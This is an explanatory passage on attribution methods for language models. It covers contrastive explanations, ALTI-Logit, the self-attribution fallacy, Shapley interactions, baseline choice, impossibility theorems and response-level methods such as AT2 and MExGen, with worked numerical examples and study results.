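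They also tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw prompts with two possible next tokens and guessed which one GPT-2 had given a higher probability. There were 20 word pairs, ten from BLiMP and ten that the model often confused, such as "wine" and "grape". Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten pairs, for a total of 4,000 guesses. They randomly assigned each pair one of five conditions. Half of the model's predictions were wrong, so students could not do well by simply picking the correct word.

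| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | |
| Gradient × input, ordinary | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Gradient × input, contrastive | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, ordinary | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 64.9% |

The contrast improved accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. After adjusting for differences between students and word pairs, Yin and Neubig report a p-value of 0.050 for this effect, right at the usual threshold for significance. The effect on perceived usefulness was larger and much clearer, at 6.3 points. When GPT-2 was wrong, students with a contrastive explanation of either kind guessed its choice 52.3 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The task also suited contrastive explanations, because the students always chose between two tokens. The study is therefore modest evidence that the contrast helps people predict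 a model, and better evidence that they find it useful.

### Following a logit difference through the model

A logit difference is also convenient for research on a model's inner workings. Each logit comes from multiplying the final list of numbers, $h$, by that token's column in the output matrix. Writing $u_t$ and $u_f$ for the two columns gives

$$z_t - z_f = h \cdot (u_t - u_f)$$

In a transformer, $h$ is the sum of the starting embedding and what each layer adds. The logit difference therefore splits exactly into one contribution per layer, which isn't possible for a probability because the softmax is not linear.

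*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) uses this to build an attribution method called ALTI-Logit. The method first calculates how much each position adds to a token's logit through the attention blocks, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier positions. But after a few layers, the numbers at one position reflect several input words, so the method estimates each word's share of that mixture and divides the position's contribution accordingly.

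In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of what is stored at the first position and a quarter at the second, so its contribution is 10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 = 6. The contrastive score is a word's contribution to the target's logit minus its contribution to the foil's. These scores leave out what is added by the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that transform each position on its own. Ferrando and colleagues analyse these blocks separately and find that some MLP components have narrow grammatical roles, such as favouring "movie" over "movies" after "William described this".

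Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit on nine of the BLiMP patterns and two further sets of sentences, using GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the known evidence more consistently than contrastive versions of gradients and erasure did, most clearly when the verb was far from its subject. In one sentence, the subject "report" required "has" instead of "have". ALTI-Logit identified "report", while the three older methods missed it and gave conflicting results. Ferrando and colleagues advise using ALTI-Logit alongside other methods for debugging, not as a definitive explanation.

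One of the additional sets contains sentences such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", where the next word should be "Evelyn". Anything that favours a person's name in general raises the logits of both names, so the difference between the two logits isolates the choice of person. Researchers have studied this task closely to find circuits, the groups of components that together produce a behaviour. In GPT-2 Small, Ferrando and colleagues found large contributions from the correct name ("Evelyn" in this example) in layers 10 and 11. Earlier circuit research had found components in those layers that copy the correct name forward and others that work against it.

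Activation patching usually has a built-in foil, because it compares two matching prompts with different answers. In the earlier example of the Colosseum and the Louvre, "Rome" and "Paris" are each other's foils. Tan and colleagues point out that such pairs are hard to construct for mistakes that models make in real use.

### Do classifiers need a foil too?

If contrasts help because a token has so many alternatives, they should matter less for a classifier with few labels. Eberle and colleagues found this in their comparison of ordinary and contrastive explanations. For film reviews with two labels, the correlation between the two was above 0.99. With only two labels, the gradient of the log-probability reduces to

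$$\nabla \log p_c = (1 - p_c)\,(\nabla z_c - \nabla z_f)$$

An ordinary explanation of this gradient therefore ranks the words exactly as a contrastive one does. This doesn't have to hold for logits, which Eberle and colleagues explained, but the two explanations would still agree if one label's logit tends to fall as the other's rises.

They then compared the explanations for the five medical occupations and for eight classes of animal. RoBERTa and GPT-2 had an added classification layer, while T5 wrote the label as text. The table gives the range of rank correlations over three sizes of each model.

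| Model | How it gives the label | Occupations | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Classification layer | 0.88–0.93 | 0.97–0.99 |
| GPT-2 | Classification layer | 0.74–0.78 | 0.70–0.86 |
| T5 | Written text | 0.38–0.62 | 0.54–0.79 |

The foil changed the explanations most for T5, the only model that generated its answer. The models also differ in architecture, so this comparison cannot prove that generating the label was the cause. Explanations with and without the foil were more alike when the model was more certain of its answer, especially for RoBERTa. Eberle and colleagues expect contrastive explanations to be especially useful for generative models.

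Researchers often recommend contrastive explanations because humans are said to explain things this way. Eberle and colleagues mainly studied how people explain. For 100 biographies, they asked some annotators to mark the words that made the person, say, a surgeon, and others to mark the words that made the person a surgeon rather than a physician. Annotators marked four words on average for the second question and eight for the first. In one biography, they marked "medical degree" only when physician was not given as the alternative, which makes sense because physicians have medical degrees too.

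Otherwise, annotators who answered different questions agreed about as well as those who answered the same one, and contrastive model explanations were no closer to the human answers than ordinary ones. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively. This weakens the case for contrastive explanations based on how people explain things, at least for tasks with a few distinct labels, but it doesn't affect Yin and Neubig's argument that predicting a token involves too many decisions to explain at once.

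### Who picks the foil?

The bank robber Willie Sutton reportedly said that he robbed banks "because that's where the money is". *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) uses the story to show how an explanation can fail if it assumes the wrong foil. The questioner wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks at all, but he explained why he robbed banks instead of other places.

An automatic tool could use the model's second most likely token as the foil. That token may be a synonym of the first, in which case the contrast explains only the choice of wording. It may also be unrelated to what surprised the user. For its exercise-recommendation task, *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) instead trained a model of human choices and used the answer a layperson would probably have given as the foil. This requires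 data on how people answer the question, which rarely exists for the next word of an arbitrary text.

Besch and Gerstenberg tested how people infer a foil that nobody has stated. About 50 participants read 15 short stories and judged what the person asking "why?" had in mind. Of three other groups of similar size, one judged what would happen next, one judged which alternative was closest to the actual event, and one judged what could have happened instead. The inferred foils correlated most strongly with judgements of what could have happened instead (0.82), followed by closeness (0.62) and prior expectation (0.58). A model's second-ranked token resembles a prior expectation, so it may be a poor guess at the foil a user has in mind.

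Asking a language model to guess the foil is not reliable either. On the same stories, Llama 3.1 70B's most common choice matched the human participants' most common choice in 12 of 15 cases. GPT-5.2's matched in 10, and two smaller models' matched in 6 and 5.

The choice of foil may be less arbitrary than the size of the vocabulary suggests. Yin and Neubig computed explanations contrasting each of a set of frequent target words with 10,000 possible foils, then grouped the foils whose explanations were similar. For the target "girl", they found separate groups for men's names, women's names, inanimate objects and other words for people. For "black", one group contained other colours and another contained nationalities and regions. A tool could offer a user a handful of these groups, each corresponding to a different question about the same token.

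### Evidence beyond grammar

In most of these tests, a grammatical rule or a fixed sentence pattern determined both the foil and the evidence. Tan and colleagues instead studied mistakes that newer models make on ordinary benchmarks. They collected wrong answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on instruction-following, agentic, mathematics and programming tasks. For each mistake, they explained the logit of the wrong token minus that of a better one. They used AttnLRP, an attribution method that passes this difference back through the layers to the input.

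Replacing the wrong token with the foil had to put the answer back on the right track. The logit difference between the two also had to be above 1, so that the wrong token was at least 2.7 times as probable as the foil. Most mistakes had no pair of tokens that met both conditions.

| Task | Benchmark | Mistakes collected | Share with a usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | IFEval | 265 | 20.8% |
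| Acting as an agent | GAIA2 | 300 | 17.0% |
| Mathematics | MATH | 91 | 40.7% |
| Programming | EvalPlus | 270 | 19.6% |

About 196 of the 926 mistakes could be explained this way. The strict rule excluded some of the others, since a small model may be unable to recover even from a sensible replacement.

For the mistakes that remained, the input scores usually revealed the problem, except in mathematics. One prompt asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas. After "In the land of thy golden halls", the smallest model ranked a comma above "and". The word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma in that model, though it clearly did in the 4-billion-parameter model. Across all four benchmarks, the most common pattern was that a relevant word had too little influence. Two of the researchers judged by hand whether the scores revealed a problem, so these findings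 depend partly on their interpretation. Covering up the highest-scoring words, about two on average, was enough to stop the model from choosing the wrong token, which is more direct evidence that the scores had found words that mattered.

Many of the mathematical mistakes remained unexplained even after Tan and colleagues traced the difference through the layers. In one, the model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4 and then added the digit 0 instead of 1. The mistake presumably came from how the model computed the power, and identifying important words in the prompt can't show how it did that.

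Using a fixed pair of tokens also lets us compare different models on the same mistake. Where the smallest Qwen3 model failed to follow an instruction, the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter versions mostly preferred the better token, and the words of the instruction counted more strongly against the wrong one than in the smallest model. The preference for the wrong token also shrank during training in Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open model with intermediate versions available.

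All the models in these experiments had fewer than 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones. The method also assumes that an answer goes wrong at one identifiable token. Tan and colleagues note that some answers fail because errors build up over several steps, and for these they suggest comparing phrases or whole reasoning steps.

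## What goes wrong when a generated passage is credited to single input words?

People who get a strange reply usually want to know which of their own words caused it. Attribution scores assign a number to every word of the prompt, but most measure something narrower than whether that word caused the reply. Readers who overlook this difference can draw false conclusions from correctly calculated numbers.

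### Credit for words the model wrote

Nguyen gives the example of a model translating "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir". If an attribution for "noir" covers both the prompt and the words generated so far, most of the credit goes to "Le chien est". This is reasonable, because those words help predict the next one. But anyone asking where the meaning of "noir" came from needs to know about "black", which is in the prompt. Nguyen coined the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that the prompt did not matter because most of the credit goes to the generated prefix.

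To prevent this, Nguyen proposes that researchers state five things with every attribution: the score it explains, the output that the score belongs to, what stays fixed, how the model generates text, and which features can receive credit. At least three different questions fit the translation example.

| Question | Score explained | What stays fixed | What can receive credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What helped the model predict "noir"? | Log-probability of "noir" | Nothing | The prompt and "Le chien est" |
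| Which prompt words account for "noir", given the words before it? | Log-probability of "noir" | "Le chien est" | The prompt |
| Which prompt words account for the whole sentence? | Log-probability of the sentence | The sentence | The prompt |

A fixed word stays in the input and still affects the prediction, but the attribution method doesn't alter or score it. In all three rows, the model generates text from left to right. A diffusion language model instead refines a whole passage over many rounds, so it has no generated prefix in this sense.

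The fallacy matters more when a developer is trying to find the cause of an error. Suppose a model summarises a document and includes a claim that isn't in it. The developer runs an attribution method on the false word, scoring both the document and the summary so far, and most of the credit goes to the preceding words of the summary. A passage in the document may still have prompted the error, but the developer might conclude that the model made up the claim from its own text, and try to fix the decoding. To find the passage, the developer would have to score only the words of the document while keeping the summary so far fixed.

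Nguyen used Integrated Gradients to measure the generated prefix's share of the credit on the same 120 factual questions as in the comparison of logits and probabilities. Counting positive and negative scores alike, the prefix received 29 per cent of the total, the question 25 per cent, and the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's message, 10 per cent. The remaining 36 per cent went to the tokens of the chat template, much of it to the marker at the start of the text, which tends to receive credit although it has no content. If the template tokens are excluded, the prefix's share is about 45 per cent, even though no answer was longer than 16 tokens and the first token of an answer has no prefix.

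The prefix's share of the attribution probably grows in longer replies. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, traced the logits of generated tokens back to features inside Qwen3-4B and recorded whether each feature belonged to the prompt or to the generated text. The generated text's share equalled the prompt's at around the 25th token and was about 55 per cent by the 30th. The prompt still mattered at the 30th token. In a separate measurement of the prompt's features alone, their combined attribution was still more than half of its peak.

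A low share for the prompt is therefore normal late in a reply. The developer with the faulty summary could compute the same shares for some of the summary's correct statements. If the prefix gets most of the credit for those too, its high share for the false word does little to explain the error.

Keeping the prefix fixed can also change which prompt words rank highest. In Nguyen's experiment, the rank correlation between the prompt scores with and without a fixed prefix was 0.63, and on average about three of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens were the same. Suppose, for example, that prompt word A raises the target by 1, but only together with a word in the prefix, while prompt word C raises it by 0.7 on its own. Without a fixed prefix, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero splits the joint effect equally between A and the prefix word, so A gets 0.5 and ranks below C. With the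 prefix fixed, A gets the full 1 and ranks above C.

Fixing the prefix can hide an input word's indirect influence. The word "French" in the instruction makes the reply start with "Le", but after "Le chien est" the model would probably continue in French even without that word. "French" may then get almost no credit for "noir", because its influence passes through words that the method keeps fixed. For this reason, some methods trace influence back through the generated text, such as the one in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025).

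High scores for the prefix are valid for answering a local question, and can show, for example, that a model repeats a phrase because it has just written it. Prompt scores computed with a fixed prefix are also valid, as long as the reader treats them as conditional on what the model had already written.

### Effects that need two words

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.05 with neither of two words in the prompt, 0.20 with only A, 0.10 with only B and 0.60 with both. A adds 0.15 if it enters first and 0.50 if it enters after B, so its Shapley value is 0.325. B adds 0.05 or 0.40, which gives 0.225. The two values sum to 0.55, the full rise from 0.05 to 0.60. But A alone adds only 0.15 and B alone only 0.05, so the rest of the rise needs both words:

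$$0.60 - 0.20 - 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.35$$

The Shapley calculation gives each word half of this 0.35, so the joint effect can't be seen in the two scores. They would be the same if A alone gave the token a probability of 0.375 and B alone 0.275, in which case there would be no joint effect. Ablating one word at a time gives scores of 0.50 for A and 0.40 for B. These add up to 0.90, more than the total rise, because ablation counts the joint effect twice.

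The joint term can also be negative. In the earlier Eiffel Tower example, where either clue was enough, it is 0.60 − 0.60 − 0.60 + 0.20 = −0.40. The ablation scores of zero in that example correctly give the effect of removing one clue, but not of removing both.

Anyone who claims that two words "work together" needs to name the scale, because the joint share of their effect depends on whether the explanation target is the probability, its logarithm or the log-odds. In probability, 0.35 of the 0.55 increase is joint, or 64 per cent. A alone makes the token four times as probable and B alone twice as probable. If these effects simply multiplied, both words together would make it eight times as probable, but the actual factor is twelve. The joint part is therefore only 16 per cent of the total on the logarithmic scale, and 31 per cent for the log-odds.

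*Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) notes that Shapley values do not account for interactions between features that depend on each other and combine non-linearly. The values do include the effect of an interaction, but they divide it among the single words. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words credit both "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment. A reader who saw only the score for "fails" might suspect that the model had mistaken it for praise. But masking "never" turns the model's prediction negative, so the positive sentiment comes from the two words together.

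Some methods score pairs or larger groups of words as well as single words. In an example from *Faith-Shap* (2022), a review of the film *Satya* contains the phrase "completely blown away". The pair "blown, away" gets a score of 0.293, and "blown" alone gets 0.146. Two other ways of defining a pair's score give similar results for this pair, 0.345 and 0.318, but differ more on other pairs. One of them ranks "the, first" second, though that pair isn't among the 15 highest scores in *Faith-Shap*.

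Kang and colleagues tested their own method on film reviews and on questions about longer texts, some of which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Explanations that included interactions reproduced the models' outputs on randomly masked inputs up to 20 per cent better than single-feature scores did. Butler (2025) reports in *ProxySPEX* that features chosen by considering interactions influence the output over 20 per cent more than features chosen by their single scores. These gains are large enough to matter, but single scores are still of some use. Interactions also take more work to find and read. According to Butler, SPEX needs tens of thousands of model runs, and a 100-word prompt contains 4,950 pairs of words.

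A Shapley value is still well defined as a word's average contribution, but it doesn't show what the word would do alone. For a pair of words suspected of interacting, four runs of the model are enough to find out: one with both words, one with each word alone, and one with neither.

### Later words depend on earlier ones

Miglani and colleagues computed a table of scores for Dave, a lawyer whose interests are golf, hiking and cooking. It is easy to misread if one forgets that each interest was scored given the ones before it. "Dave" got −0.45 for cooking. The scores must be changes in log-probability, since "Palm Coast" scores 1.08 for golf and no probability can change by more than 1. On average, then, the name multiplied the probability of "cooking" by about 0.64.

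It is tempting to conclude that the model considers Dave an unlikely cook. But by the time it predicts "cooking", the model has already read that this person plays golf and hikes. The score compares Dave with somebody else who also plays golf and hikes, and that comparison can come out differently from one between Dave and somebody else in general. Suppose the training data contained 100 lists of interests for each of two names:

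| Name | Lists with golf | Share of these with cooking | Lists without golf | Share of these with cooking | All lists with cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 60 | 20% | 40 | 70% | 40% |
| The other name | 10 | 40% | 90 | 30% | 31% |

In these invented figures, cooking is more common for Dave than for the other person overall, but half as common once golf is on the list. A model that matched the figures would therefore give "Dave" a score of −0.69 for "cooking" after "golf". The real model may well associate men less with cooking, as Miglani and colleagues suspect. To test that, one could score "cooking" as the first interest, directly after "His personal interests include".

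Adding up each row of the table gives another result. The scores for the three interests sum to 0.59 for "lawyer" and to between −0.25 and −0.07 for each of the other four features. By this measure, only the occupation made this set of interests more likely, although "Palm Coast" and "lawyer" both have high scores for golf.

All of these scores also depend on the words that replaced the original ones. In one of the paper's code examples, "Sarah" replaces "Dave", "Seattle" replaces "Palm Coast", and "doctor" replaces "lawyer". For the table, the replacement for "Dave" apparently came from a distribution of common first names. Such a score compares "Dave" with an average over those names, some of which are also men's, so it would probably understate the contrast with a woman's name.

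Even the sign of a score can depend on the baseline. Suppose "golf" has a probability of 0.30 for a resident of Palm Coast, 0.10 for one of Seattle and 0.60 for one of Pinehurst, a golf resort in North Carolina. Ablation then gives "Palm Coast" a log-probability score of 1.10 with Seattle as the baseline and −0.69 with Pinehurst as the baseline. The city's importance is defined only relative to a baseline.

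The golf table does support longer, more specific claims. For example, replacing "Palm Coast" with its baseline made "golf" about a third as probable on average, and replacing "Dave" made "cooking" more probable in a list that already included golf and hiking.

### Prompts that nobody would write

Attribution methods that rerun the model do so on altered prompts, many of which are unlike any text in the training data. The code example has five features: name, city, state, occupation and pronoun. Computing Shapley values for them involves up to 32 combinations of original and replacement words. In 24 of these, the name doesn't match the pronoun or the city doesn't match the state, as in "Sarah lives in Palm Coast, WA and is a doctor. His personal interests include".

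Amara and colleagues raise this problem for tests of explanations, which also delete words, but it affects the scores themselves too, as in the earlier example "The capital of is". If "His" after "Sarah" disrupts the model's predictions, the scores of the name and the pronoun include some of that disruption, which looks like evidence of an association with gender.

Miglani and colleagues suggest grouping closely related features, such as city with state and name with pronoun. That leaves three features and eight prompts, all of which make sense. But one can then no longer tell the effect of the name from that of the pronoun. This may not matter much, since the two rarely vary separately in real texts.

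Tokenizers also cause difficulty by splitting words. In an example from Amara and colleagues, "My grandpa went to Himalayas and saw a", the tokenizer splits "Himalayas" into "Himal" and "ayas". If one piece is removed, the model may still be able to infer the word from the other, so each piece's score partly measures how well the model can infer the word without it.

Splitting a word can also shift credit between words. Suppose the probability of some continuation rises by 0.60 only when both "went" and "Himalayas" are present. Treated as two features, they get 0.30 each. If the tokenizer splits "Himalayas" into two pieces and the rise requires both pieces as well as "went", each of the three features gets 0.20. "Himalayas" now gets 0.40 in total and "went" gets 0.20, although the model and its predictions are the same.

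Amara and colleagues suggest treating all the tokens of a word as a single player in the Shapley calculation, which restores the equal split. They also mention giving each token the average score of the word's tokens. This makes the word look uniform in a coloured display but doesn't solve the problem, because the word's total stays at 0.40.

More natural replacements avoid broken text, but they change what the score measures. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) describes two common choices, a fixed baseline or plausible words drawn from a language model such as BERT. If BERT fills the gap in "Palm Coast, ___", it will mostly suggest Florida again, so the state will get a score close to zero even if the model being explained relies on it. A fixed replacement such as Washington avoids this but creates a place that doesn't exist.

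How different the replacement is from the original word also matters. Amara and colleagues vary the sentence "My sister went to the park and saw a" by changing "park" to "school" or "basement". They would choose replacements by distance from the original word in an embedding space, but they admit that the cut-off distance is subjective and it isn't clear which layer of a model captures meaning best.

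A score is most trustworthy when somebody might have written both the original and the altered prompt. It then measures a difference between two realistic situations, and a reader can check it by looking at the two prompts. An average over hundreds of garbled prompts mostly reflects how the model handles garbled text.

### Reasons and edits

Even a well-chosen comparison measures a word's influence without explaining it. If "Palm Coast" makes "golf" three times as probable, the model may associate the city with golf courses, with retired people or with wealth, and the score would be the same in each case. Looking inside the model doesn't always give a single explanation either. Cho and colleagues sampled many answers to the same question and found that some with similar meanings relied on different internal features, while others with different meanings relied on similar ones. A score therefore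 shows that the model wrote something "because of" a word only in the sense that the word raised the probability compared with its replacement.

A score is also an unreliable guide to what an edit would do. The two-word example can be extended to three models that all give A a Shapley value of 0.325 and B a value of 0.225:

| Model | Neither word | Only A | Only B | Both | After deleting A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
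| The words reinforce each other | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | Falls by 0.50 |
| The words act separately | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.275 | 0.60 | Falls by 0.325 |
| The words get in each other's way | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Rises by 0.10 |

In the last model, A has a clearly positive score, yet deleting it makes the token more probable. The score is positive because A raises the token's probability a lot when B is absent, and the Shapley calculation averages this increase with the decrease A causes when B is present.

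*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores sum to the change from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

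Suppose somebody wants to use the scores to decide whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases slightly from its actual value. The theorem has two conditions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around this value, and the baseline must put some weight outside the range in question. The model must also come from a class rich enough to behave in either way within the range and as a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere, which ordinary neural networks satisfy. Under these conditions, every rule that decides from the scores alone obeys

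$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the chance of answering "rises" when that is true, and sensitivity is the chance of answering "falls" when that is true. Each is measured on the model in the class for which the rule does worst. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on both, so no rule can beat it. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours, such as "the output depends on this feature" and "it doesn't". The proof works because a complete and linear score also depends on how the model behaves far from the actual input. One can change the model there to give the score any desired value, while leaving the model unchanged near the input.

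The theorem is about the worst case, so some scores may still be accurate. But the scores alone give no guarantee, so anyone who trusts them is relying on some further assumption about the model. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the problem also arises outside contrived cases. For one family of simple polynomials with randomly chosen coefficients, the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

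They then trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test of whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets but not on the image datasets.

None of these experiments used a language model, and the theorem assumes continuous features. Embeddings are continuous, and Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof would extend to discrete features with more than a few values, which would include a choice among many possible words. The theorem doesn't directly cover a word that is either present or absent, but the three models in the table show that the same failure can happen there. Gradients are provably reliable for small enough changes, but this helps little with text because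 replacing a word is rarely a small change.

Nguyen points out that the theorem does not apply to Integrated Gradients on the mixture-of-experts model, because the method was not complete there. This is little reassurance, since being incomplete does not make a method a better guide to edits.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. This can take many runs for continuous features. In their example, reliably checking whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten pixels takes about 20,000. Somebody editing a prompt usually has only a few changes in mind, and testing whether one of them makes the original reply less likely takes two runs. Attribution scores can still help in choosing which changes to try first.

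## How can a whole response be explained instead?

When we test an edit directly, we still have to choose what to measure. Suppose a model answers a question about a report, and we delete one sentence from the report to see how much the answer depended on it. We can rescore the original answer by calculating how much less probable it has become, or we can have the model write a new answer and measure how much it differs from the original. Either way, we get one number for the whole answer, which an attribution method can divide among the words or sentences of the prompt.

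### Rescoring the original reply

Rescoring usually explains the sequence log-probability. With $y$ for a reply of $T$ tokens and $x_{\neg i}$ for the prompt without part $i$, ablation gives

$$\phi_i = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x_{\neg i}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P(y_t \mid x_{\neg i}, y_{<t})\bigr]$$

A reply's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, each conditioned on the original tokens before it. Shapley values add up in the same way, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues summed the SHAP library's token explanations to get one explanation per reply. Opposing effects cancel when summed, as they did for "Palm Coast", which raised the score for golf but lowered it for hiking.

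A single token can also dominate the total. Suppose a reply has 20 tokens, one of which is a person's name. Deleting one source sentence lowers the name's probability from 0.80 to 0.04 and leaves the other 19 tokens unchanged. The reply's log-probability falls by 3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), an average of 0.15 per token. Deleting another sentence, which sets the tone, makes each of the 20 tokens about 14 per cent less probable, which is also a fall of 0.15 per token. Both sentences get the same score, although only the first supplied a fact.

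Captum adds up the log-probabilities of the reply's tokens, while Monteiro Paes and colleagues average them so that long and short replies are comparable. Either way, the parts of the prompt rank in the same order for a given reply. But in a 200-token reply, the lost name would lower the average by only 0.015. The simplest remedy is to look at each token's log-probability, which the same run of the model provides. Another is to explain a shorter stretch of text. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) scores each sentence of a reply separately and keeps the sentences before it fixed.

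Their starting point is a method that fits a simple formula to many ablations. It divides the prompt into sources, such as sentences, and removes a random set of them in each run. It records the probability of the original reply each time, then finds the weights $w_i$ that best predict the results:

$$\hat{f}(v) = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if source $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weights are the attribution scores. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) uses this method with a document's sentences as the sources. It fits the log-odds of the reply's probability because log-odds, like the output of a linear model, can take any value, while probabilities must stay between 0 and 1.

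Removing several sources at once helps when they repeat each other. In the earlier Eiffel Tower example, the probability of "France" was 0.60 with either clue or both, and 0.20 with neither. A linear fit to the four possible prompts, on the probability scale and with a constant term, gives each clue a weight of 0.20. The fit correctly predicts a drop of 0.40 when both clues are missing, but it predicts a drop of 0.20 when only one is missing, when the true drop is zero.

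Scoring sets of words directly avoids this error. For example, a program could look for the five words whose joint removal makes the reply least probable. But a 100-word prompt contains about 75 million sets of five words, too many to try them all. Building the set one word at a time can also fail. In the Eiffel Tower example, neither clue looks important at the first step. Repetition of this kind is common, for instance when a search tool gives a model two documents that state the same fact.

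Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the linear method with 32 to 256 ablations per reply. To avoid repeating this work for every new reply, they developed AT2, which predicts the effects of ablation from the model's attention weights. These are numbers that show how much each attention head, a component that brings in information from earlier positions, draws on each earlier token. AT2 calculates the score of source $s_i$ as

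$$\phi_i = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s_i)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s_i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to the source, averaged over the tokens of the reply. The coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ express how informative each head is. To learn them, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran 32 ablations on each of 2,000 examples, or about 64,000 forward passes. Scoring a new reply then took less than half the time of one forward pass. Compared with 32 ablations per reply, the training pays for itself after about 2,000 replies.

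For summaries and answers to questions, AT2 predicted the effects of ablation about as well as the linear method did with many ablations. Averaging the attention of all heads did much worse, especially for Phi-3.5-mini. In one example, that model read a report of an American football game and wrote that a kicker had made field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. AT2 gave high scores to the words about those kicks, whereas the average ranked a seemingly arbitrary token first.

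Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to shorten prompts. Answering each question required two passages hidden among irrelevant ones. They kept only the highest-scoring passages and asked the model again. Across 4,000 questions, its answers improved, and they improved more than when the linear method with 32 ablations chose the passages. This is useful evidence because the quality of the new answers doesn't depend on any attribution target.

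Rescoring needs the log-probability of every token in the original reply, so an interface that returns only the few most probable tokens is not enough. Some interfaces return log-probabilities for text the user submits, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues used this feature to obtain them from Granite 3.3, an IBM model. The user can then submit the altered prompt together with the original reply and request no new tokens.

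### Comparing what the replies mean

If an interface returns only text, a reply can still be explained by regenerating it from an altered prompt and comparing the result with the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues built a framework for this called MExGen. It can also use log-probabilities, but most of its scalarizers, the functions that turn a comparison into a number, need only the two texts. In one example, a model answers a question about where Beyoncé was born from a short biography. Its original answer, "She was born and raised in Houston", scores 1.0. When the part about Houston is removed from the biography, the model replies that the answer is not in the context, which scores 0.01. When "and raised" is removed, it replies "She was born in Houston". This answers the question equally well but scores only 0.4, because the score depends on how the scalarizer compares the texts.

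They tried five such comparisons with C-LIME, a version of LIME that removes at most two or three units at a time. The table shows how closely the resulting rankings of the input units matched those from the average log-probability. DistilBART wrote the news summaries, and Flan-T5-Large answered the questions.

| Scalarizer | How it compares the new reply with the original | Rank correlation with log-probability, summaries | The same, questions |
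|---|---|---|---|
| Sim | Similarity of the two texts' embeddings | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| BERT | Similarity of their tokens' embeddings, after matching | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| BART | Probability of the original according to a second model that reads the new reply | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| SUMM | Nearly the same calculation, as in the SHAP library | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Log NLI | Log-odds that each text implies the other | 0.55 | 0.37 |

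The five agreed with one another much better, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.95. Regenerating rather than rescoring therefore changed the rankings more than the choice of text comparison did.

To see which rankings were better, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-ranked parts of the input and measured how much the output changed. A scalarizer usually did best when it was also used to measure the change. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using the log-probability when it is available, because its explanations did well on every measure. Among the text-only scalarizers, BERT came closest to the log-probability.

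In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, however, 57 per cent thought the BERT explanations better described how the model had produced a summary, and 35 per cent chose the log-probability ones. The participants could judge only whether an explanation looked right, so the result is better evidence of what people find convincing than of how the model works.

MExGen generates fewer replies by scoring sentences first and then dividing only the most important ones into phrases or words. With 10 altered prompts per unit, the setting for DistilBART, scoring an article of 20 sentences takes 200 replies. If each sentence has 10 phrases, dividing the top three leaves 17 sentences and 30 phrases to score, which takes another 470 replies, or 670 in total. Scoring all 200 phrases from the start would take 2,000.

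Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tried asking the model which parts of the input mattered, which takes much less computation, but MExGen's rankings did better in their removal test. On one set of summaries with Granite 3.3, C-LIME scored 18.9 and the model's own ranking scored 9.5. With the much larger DeepSeek-V3 on another set, the scores were closer, at 14.1 and 13.5. The test also favoured MExGen, because it measured the effect of removing text with the same scalarizer that had produced MExGen's scores.

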